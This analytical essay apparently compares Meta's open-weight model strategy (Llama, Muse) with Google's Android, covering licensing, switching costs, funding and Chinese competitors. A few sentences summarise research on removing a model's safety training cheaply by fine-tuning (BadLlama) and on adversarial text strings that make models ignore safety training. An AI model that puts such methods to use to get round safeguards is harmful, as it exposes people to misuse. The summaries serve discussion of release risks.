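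In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition of open source AI. To meet it, a developer has to release the weights, the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta replied that no single definition of open source AI exists and that the older definitions don't suit models. Muse Glimmer would probably not meet the new definition, despite its Apache licence. Meta made it by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Outsiders couldn't have repeated the process because they couldn't download the larger Muse model.

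The "open source" label has legal consequences in Europe, where the AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence with limits based on the number of users does not qualify. Meta has also become more careful with the term, and its announcement of Muse Spark Open describes the model as "open-weight".

We can't infer much about who has power over users from whether a licence meets the 1998 Open Source Definition. Android's open core meets it, but Google still decided which forks could succeed. Llama doesn't meet it, yet Meta has much less control over a company that has downloaded the weights than Google had over those forks.

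### How hard it is to leave

The European Commission pointed out that someone who moves from Android to an iPhone may lose apps, data and contacts and has to learn a new system. Developers write apps for the phone systems with the most users, and those apps attract more users, so it is hard for a new system to get started.

Models have this problem much less. At Meta's first conference for Llama developers, in April 2025, Zuckerberg presented the ease of leaving as an advantage, saying that developers could "mix and match" models and use DeepSeek or Qwen for whatever those models did better. This appeals to developers, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Meta gains a hold over them.

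John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, suggested in July 2024 that programming languages were a better parallel than Linux. Dozens of languages coexist, and all are open, including those that companies lead. Gruber reasoned that a closed product needs lasting protection from competitors, and doubted that language models have any. The parallel fits the variety of open models in 2026 much better than Android does. If anything, it overstates how hard it is to switch models. A company that changes programming languages has to rewrite its software, but most instructions to a model are in ordinary English and can be reused with another model.

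Meta does not own the common technical interface either. Developers can send requests to Muse Spark 1.2 through Vercel in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic designed. The instructions with Unsloth's copy of Muse Spark Open also explain how to set up a local server compatible with OpenAI's format. Android's programming interface kept developers on Google's system, but the AI interfaces that developers know best come from the closed sellers, and open models now use them too.

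Moving to another model still takes work. Companies often fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, but the resulting changes to its weights are useless in a model with a different design. They can reuse the examples, but they have to pay for the training again. Instructions may need rewriting too. Melanie Sclar and three colleagues showed in 2023 that trivial changes in a prompt's format could alter a Llama 2 model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, and that formats that suited one model often did not suit another. Software that lets a model search files or make bookings may also break if the new model formats its requests differently. A bank or hospital then has to test everything again before it can rely on the result.

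These costs tie a company to the model it already has rather than to Meta. Llama 4 had a different internal design from Llama 3, so a customer with a fine-tuned Llama 3 model had to redo most of this work whether it moved to Llama 4 or to Qwen. It could also stay on Llama 3 indefinitely without asking Meta. Most Android apps, by contrast, keep working when Google releases a new version of Android, so Google's past success helps it keep users, while Meta has to win them again with each new design.

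### "The Google Android play"

Fight for the Future (2026), an American digital rights group, suggested that this could change. It was responding to a long essay in favour of open AI that Zuckerberg published on 10 August, the day Muse Glimmer came out. Matt Lane, the group's senior policy counsel, agreed with Zuckerberg that people need open AI, partly so that they can understand and counter attacks that use it. But he warned that Zuckerberg was "probably running the Google Android play". In Lane's account, Meta would use free licences to take over the market, then add parts that it controlled and that kept the public dependent on it. He thought that a world in which everyone used a Meta system would be a defeat even if the system were fully open source.

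Google's history with Android suggests that the clearest sign of Meta keeping control would be a service that open Muse models need to work well and that only Meta supplies, such as a store of tools for AI agents or a way for agents to make payments. Another would be contracts requiring hosts to promote Meta's products or drop competing models. Both would matter much more if customers could not easily do without Muse, since Google could enforce its terms only because manufacturers could not give up the Play Store.

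Meta does have some of the necessary products. Its developer site advertises a paid interface to its models and a programming tool, Muse Code, alongside the open models. Meta also sells Muse Spark 1.2 at a much lower price to customers who let it train on their requests and the model's answers, according to Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*. An independent host that doesn't train models has less use for such data and would struggle to match the discount. Google likewise collected valuable data from Android phones. But Meta's customers can pay the normal price or go elsewhere, and developers can run Muse Spark Open without Muse Code. The licence terms that Riley reports don't require hosts to offer Meta's other products either.

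So far the evidence supports only the first half of the warning, that Meta gives models away to gain users. Meta is also far from dominating the market, since Chinese companies made the open models that grew fastest in 2026.

### No way to recall a model

The control that the Commission objected to also lets Google protect users. In March 2011, after more than 50 malicious apps had appeared in its store, Google remotely deleted them from people's phones and sent out a program to repair the damage. It can now update Play Services and parts of Android itself remotely too. But it relies on manufacturers for many other fixes, and it cannot reach phones that don't use its services.

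Meta can't repair or delete a model on someone else's computer. It can publish a better version, or end the licence of a user who breaks the rules, but the old file still works. When the first Llama leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept spreading. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta said this broke its rules. A licence works best against companies that are easy to find and have a lot to lose in a lawsuit, such as those that host Muse Spark Open.

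Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it, because users would run it without the filters on Meta's own services. Users can undo that safety training with further training. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights for less than $200. Doing the same to Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion, would cost more, and Meta may have made it harder. Meta says the model met its thresholds for release, but it released the weights before the full evaluation report and could not take them back if the report changed its assessment or anyone else's.

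In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that open models would nonetheless be safer than closed ones. He said they would do less accidental harm because more people can examine them and find their faults. On deliberate harm, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check criminals who have less. He returned to this argument in the August 2026 essay, calling "balance of power" the "foundation of safety", as Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports.

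Outside scrutiny has exposed flaws in open models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models, including Vicuna, to find strings of text that made a model ignore its safety training and often worked on ChatGPT and other closed models too. OpenAI could then change ChatGPT for all its users at once, but people running Vicuna had to protect their own copies, and anyone who wanted a model without safeguards had no reason to do so. Scrutiny therefore helps careful users and future models more than it limits the misuse of models already in circulation.

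The balance-of-power argument is strongest for computer security, where a software company can use the same model as an attacker to find weaknesses before the attacker does, though a hospital using the software stays exposed until it installs the fix. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because a government with a thousand times more computing power than a terrorist group still needs months to test and manufacture a vaccine. Keeping a model on Meta's own servers before releasing the weights offers some protection in both cases, since Meta can watch for misuse while it can still cut off access. Meta allowed about two months for this with Muse Spark 1.2.

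## Who pays to keep the free model current

A free model keeps working as well as it did at release, but closed models keep improving, and customers will pay more and more for the difference until someone releases a better free one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how quickly open models fall behind by finding, for each major one, the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, 29 days later, it was 93 days behind because Moonshot had not replaced it.

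An old model can still compete for easier work. Mozilla found that open and closed models could both do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, while open models reached tasks of eight to twelve hours about four months after closed ones. A shop can keep sorting its emails with last year's free model. But free models can hold down the price of the best closed models only if someone keeps paying to train new ones.

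Google pays for Android out of search advertising and its cut of app sales. In 2016 a lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google over Android, told a court that Android had brought Google $31 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit since its launch. Other companies also help develop Android. Qualcomm writes the software that connects it to Qualcomm's chips, and Samsung let people run two apps side by side years before Google built this into Android.

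Outsiders' work on Llama is much harder to combine. A fine-tuned copy helps the developer who made it, but Meta can't merge thousands of such copies into its next model. Meta can borrow ideas and cheaper ways of running a model, as Luke Sernau predicted in his Google memo, but it still has to pay for the next large training run.

### What a release costs Meta

Advertising brought in nearly all of Meta's revenue of about $200 billion in 2025. Meta spent about $72 billion that year on data centres, servers and other capital projects, which also serve its feeds and ads. Since Zuckerberg says Meta would train models for its own apps anyway, releasing one only means giving up sales and letting rivals learn whatever they can from it.

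Suppose, with invented figures, that a model costs $1 billion to train and that Meta could make $200 million by selling access to it. If releasing the weights halved those sales, the release would cost Meta $100 million plus the value of what rivals learn. But if Meta's apps could do just as well with another company's model, Meta would have to justify the whole $1 billion training cost.

In the spring of 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Zuckerberg why Meta wouldn't use somebody else's open model if there were plenty of good ones (*Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*). Zuckerberg replied that none was exactly what Meta wanted. Meta had chosen the sizes of its Llama 4 models so that each would fit on one server and answer quickly enough for spoken conversation. He was happy for a team at Meta to use Anthropic's Claude for a particular programming tool, but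 he didn't want to depend on others for everything.

Zuckerberg also doubted that other companies would keep releasing models if Meta stopped, since some might be doing it only to compete with Meta. He used Android as a warning about relying on another company's generosity, saying it had become "more and more closed" without an open alternative.

Meta could have recovered some of Llama's training cost by selling access, but that would have used chips it wanted for itself. Zuckerberg told Stratechery that Meta had always earned more from an extra chip by using it to choose posts and advertisements. He planned to offer a paid interface to Llama at close to cost, mainly so that developers had one version they knew would work. Several outside hosts had set up Llama 4 incorrectly, which gave many people a bad first impression of it. Because Meta released the weights, other companies could do most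 of the serving on their own chips.

Meta also tried to share the cost of training. In April 2025 The Information reported that Meta had asked Microsoft, Amazon and others to help pay for Llama. Zuckerberg confirmed the talks to Stratechery but said "so far it hasn't come together". Companies he had expected to save money by adopting Llama had started building their own models instead. He thought rising costs might eventually make some of them give up.

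Phone makers had mostly been willing to give up their own operating systems for Android, but the large cloud companies wanted their own models. They also had little reason to contribute to Llama when they could already offer it to customers, even if they owed Meta a share of the revenue.

### Zuckerberg's conditions

In Patel's April 2024 interview, *Mark Zuckerberg — Llama 3, $10B models, Caesar Augustus, & 1 GW datacenters*, Zuckerberg said Meta would hold back a model if its abilities changed in some way that made release irresponsible. He suggested judging this by whether Meta could limit the harm, rather than by whether the model could do any particular thing.

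Zuckerberg's other condition was commercial. Patel asked whether Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion, and Zuckerberg answered, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." He said Meta published its infrastructure but not the code for Instagram. The decision would be trickier, he said, if the model became "more of the product itself", because Meta would then be commoditizing itself. He didn't think this had happened yet. He did not know how much Meta would earn from cloud companies that resold Llama, and said this income wasn't the main purpose.

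Three months later, he published a letter that committed Meta much more firmly to open AI for the long term. Meta's actions fit the earlier conditions better than they fit the letter.

### Llama 4 and the closed Muse Spark

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Maverick first ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. But Meta had entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that nobody could download. The released version ranked 35th by the time of Patel's second interview. Zuckerberg said tuning a model to rank near the top had been "relatively easy" and that such rankings had misled Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores on particular benchmarks.

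In the same interview, Zuckerberg defended Llama 4 as a model for Meta's own products. He said people using a chat app want a good answer in half a second and won't wait half a minute for a better one. That may be right for WhatsApp, but many outside developers wanted a model that could work through a long programming problem, and Meta hadn't released a Llama model designed for that kind of reasoning. A model that Meta builds for itself and then gives away may not be the one outsiders need. Google has less freedom to design Android around its own needs because manufacturers have to be able to sell phones that run it.

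Zuckerberg had told Patel that a much larger model, Behemoth, would be the first Llama "sort of at the frontier". Meta never released it. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Zuckerberg's forecast that Llama would lead the industry from 2025 was badly wrong. It looked plausible when he made it, since Raschka puts the largest Llama 3.1 model only 71 days behind closed models at its launch. But Meta then fell further behind, and Llama 4 was the last Llama generation.

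On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that, for safety reasons, Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*). The following April, Meta released Muse Spark, its first major model in a year, without the weights. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave it 52 on an index of general ability, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Muse Spark*, 2026).

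Free models quickly caught up with Muse Spark. By the end of April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro had scored 54 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro had scored 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Meta kept rivals from studying Muse Spark by withholding it, but customers who wanted a free model of similar ability waited only about three weeks.

Futurism's *Missing Spark* reported that Meta had trained Muse Spark partly on other companies' open models, including one from Alibaba. When Meta released its own weights, it would have to accept that other companies could use them in the same way.

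Some developers who had built on Llama felt abandoned. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported their concern about losing the open models. Osmani, a software engineer who liked the new model and was starting to use it, called Meta's decision understandable but hoped it was temporary. Developers' existing copies of Llama still worked but would fall further behind every month without a successor.

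In July 2026 Meta began selling access to its models with Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War* described Meta as changing from an open alternative to OpenAI into a cheap closed competitor. The change removed one of Zuckerberg's 2024 reasons for giving Llama away, which was that Meta didn't sell access to models and so had no sales to lose.

### A partial return to open models

In his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg announced Meta's return to open models and argued that a few institutions should not control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He also described how Meta would pay for wide access. Billions of people would get a free version, and those who wanted more computing power would bid for it in a continuous auction. In 2025 he had thought Meta's chips were worth more running its own feeds and ads, but by the time of the essay he expected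 to sell some of their capacity directly to the public.

Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* reported a narrower promise than its title suggests. Zuckerberg said that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models". The first was Muse Glimmer, with about 30 billion weights. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check whether models met them.

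Zuckerberg also opposed restrictions on foreign open models and wanted Washington to remove obstacles for American ones, including disadvantages in access to training data. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, thought the new policy might help Meta regain momentum and win support from users and the government. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described it as another restart of a struggling strategy. Both explanations fit the timing, because Meta's closed models had not taken the lead either.

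On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which contains the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The model uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token, so it is much cheaper to run than its size suggests. Meta said two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers could run it together.

Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that by then Meta had a better model, Muse Wonder, which it wanted to keep proprietary. Selling a model first and releasing its weights later reduces the cost of giving it away, because the customers who will pay the most have already moved to the next model. But it also limits how much pressure Meta can put on OpenAI or Anthropic, since Meta never gives away its best model.

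In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes the Interconnects newsletter, called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". He estimated that it and Beam, from the American start-up Reflection, had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without those two, more than 20 Chinese models would have been better than any Western one. Even so, Meta was competing with Chinese models that were already two or three months old, such as Kimi K3 from July and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 from August. Lambert described the American models as behind but relevant. Meta soon lost its lead among them when Amazon released a stronger open model, Ergo, on 1 December.

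### Chinese companies take Llama's place

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 open models. Alibaba's Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million. All Chinese models had 1.15 billion, which leaves only about 200 million for DeepSeek, Kimi and every other Chinese family.

The change was even greater among derivatives, the models that people make by adapting an existing one. Llama's share of each month's new derivatives fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, while Qwen's reached 69%. Google's Gemma had about 10%, and DeepSeek, Kimi and all others together had roughly the remaining 10%.

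These figures understate the importance of DeepSeek and Kimi. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which people can run on their own machines and automated software often downloads repeatedly. A company that hosts a very large model for thousands of customers may download it only once. DeepSeek had 31% of open-model use on OpenRouter in January 2026, and Xiaomi had 27%. Llama's share had fallen from 37% a year earlier to zero, although the data covers only the ten most popular open models each month.

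Researchers also moved to Chinese models. Of the papers that used only one model family and chose an open one, half used Qwen and 60.5% used a Chinese family, including Qwen, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). But a free model can stay in use long after it stops competing with the best. People kept using Llama after Meta stopped improving it, and its downloads rose by about 150 million between September 2025 and March 2026.

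In December 2026, Raschka estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, was about three months behind the best closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months for the year. The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open ones four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions they haven't seen.

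Meta released no major open model in the sixteen months between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer, which was a fairly good test of Zuckerberg's worry that others would stop if Meta did. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba kept releasing open models, and even OpenAI released the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. He had more reason to worry about terms, because by the summer of 2026 several Chinese companies had begun to charge large hosts or hold back their biggest models.

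### How the new suppliers pay

The supply of free models no longer depends on one company. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), a Harvard lecture, traces a timeline from Llama through the French company Mistral to DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM in less than four years. If Android's role is to keep a good free product on the market, this changing group now fills it better than Meta does. But Google could count on Android to support a very profitable business, and few of the new suppliers have anything comparable.

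Lambert argued in *Interconnects* in March 2026 that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models. He thought Meta's original reason, commoditizing a complement, was hard to sustain as costs rose. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also treats the future of open models as a question of economics more than ability.

Alibaba and Amazon, with their cloud businesses, come closest to Google's position. But they can rent out computers to run any free model, including one that someone else trained, so each has a reason to let others pay for the training. Xiaomi can fund its models from phone and car sales. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which financed its early work.

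Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are in a weaker position because AI is their main business. Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 while both were losing money. Moonshot relies on private investors and on selling access to its models. It was short of computing capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, and releasing Kimi K3's weights let other companies serve customers it could not serve itself. Moonshot wants fees from those companies, which would give it income from those customers. All three developers can keep releasing models only while investors accept the losses or enough customers pay, and charging more makes the models less free.

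Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, has a different motive. Lambert explained in November 2026 that if a few large companies owned all the good models, they could design their own chips and buy fewer from Nvidia. Nvidia therefore gains when many companies run open models. Lambert called the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for American open models, even though Nvidia's financial interest had not changed. Meta's policy depends even more on one person, Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes and has already reversed the policy twice.
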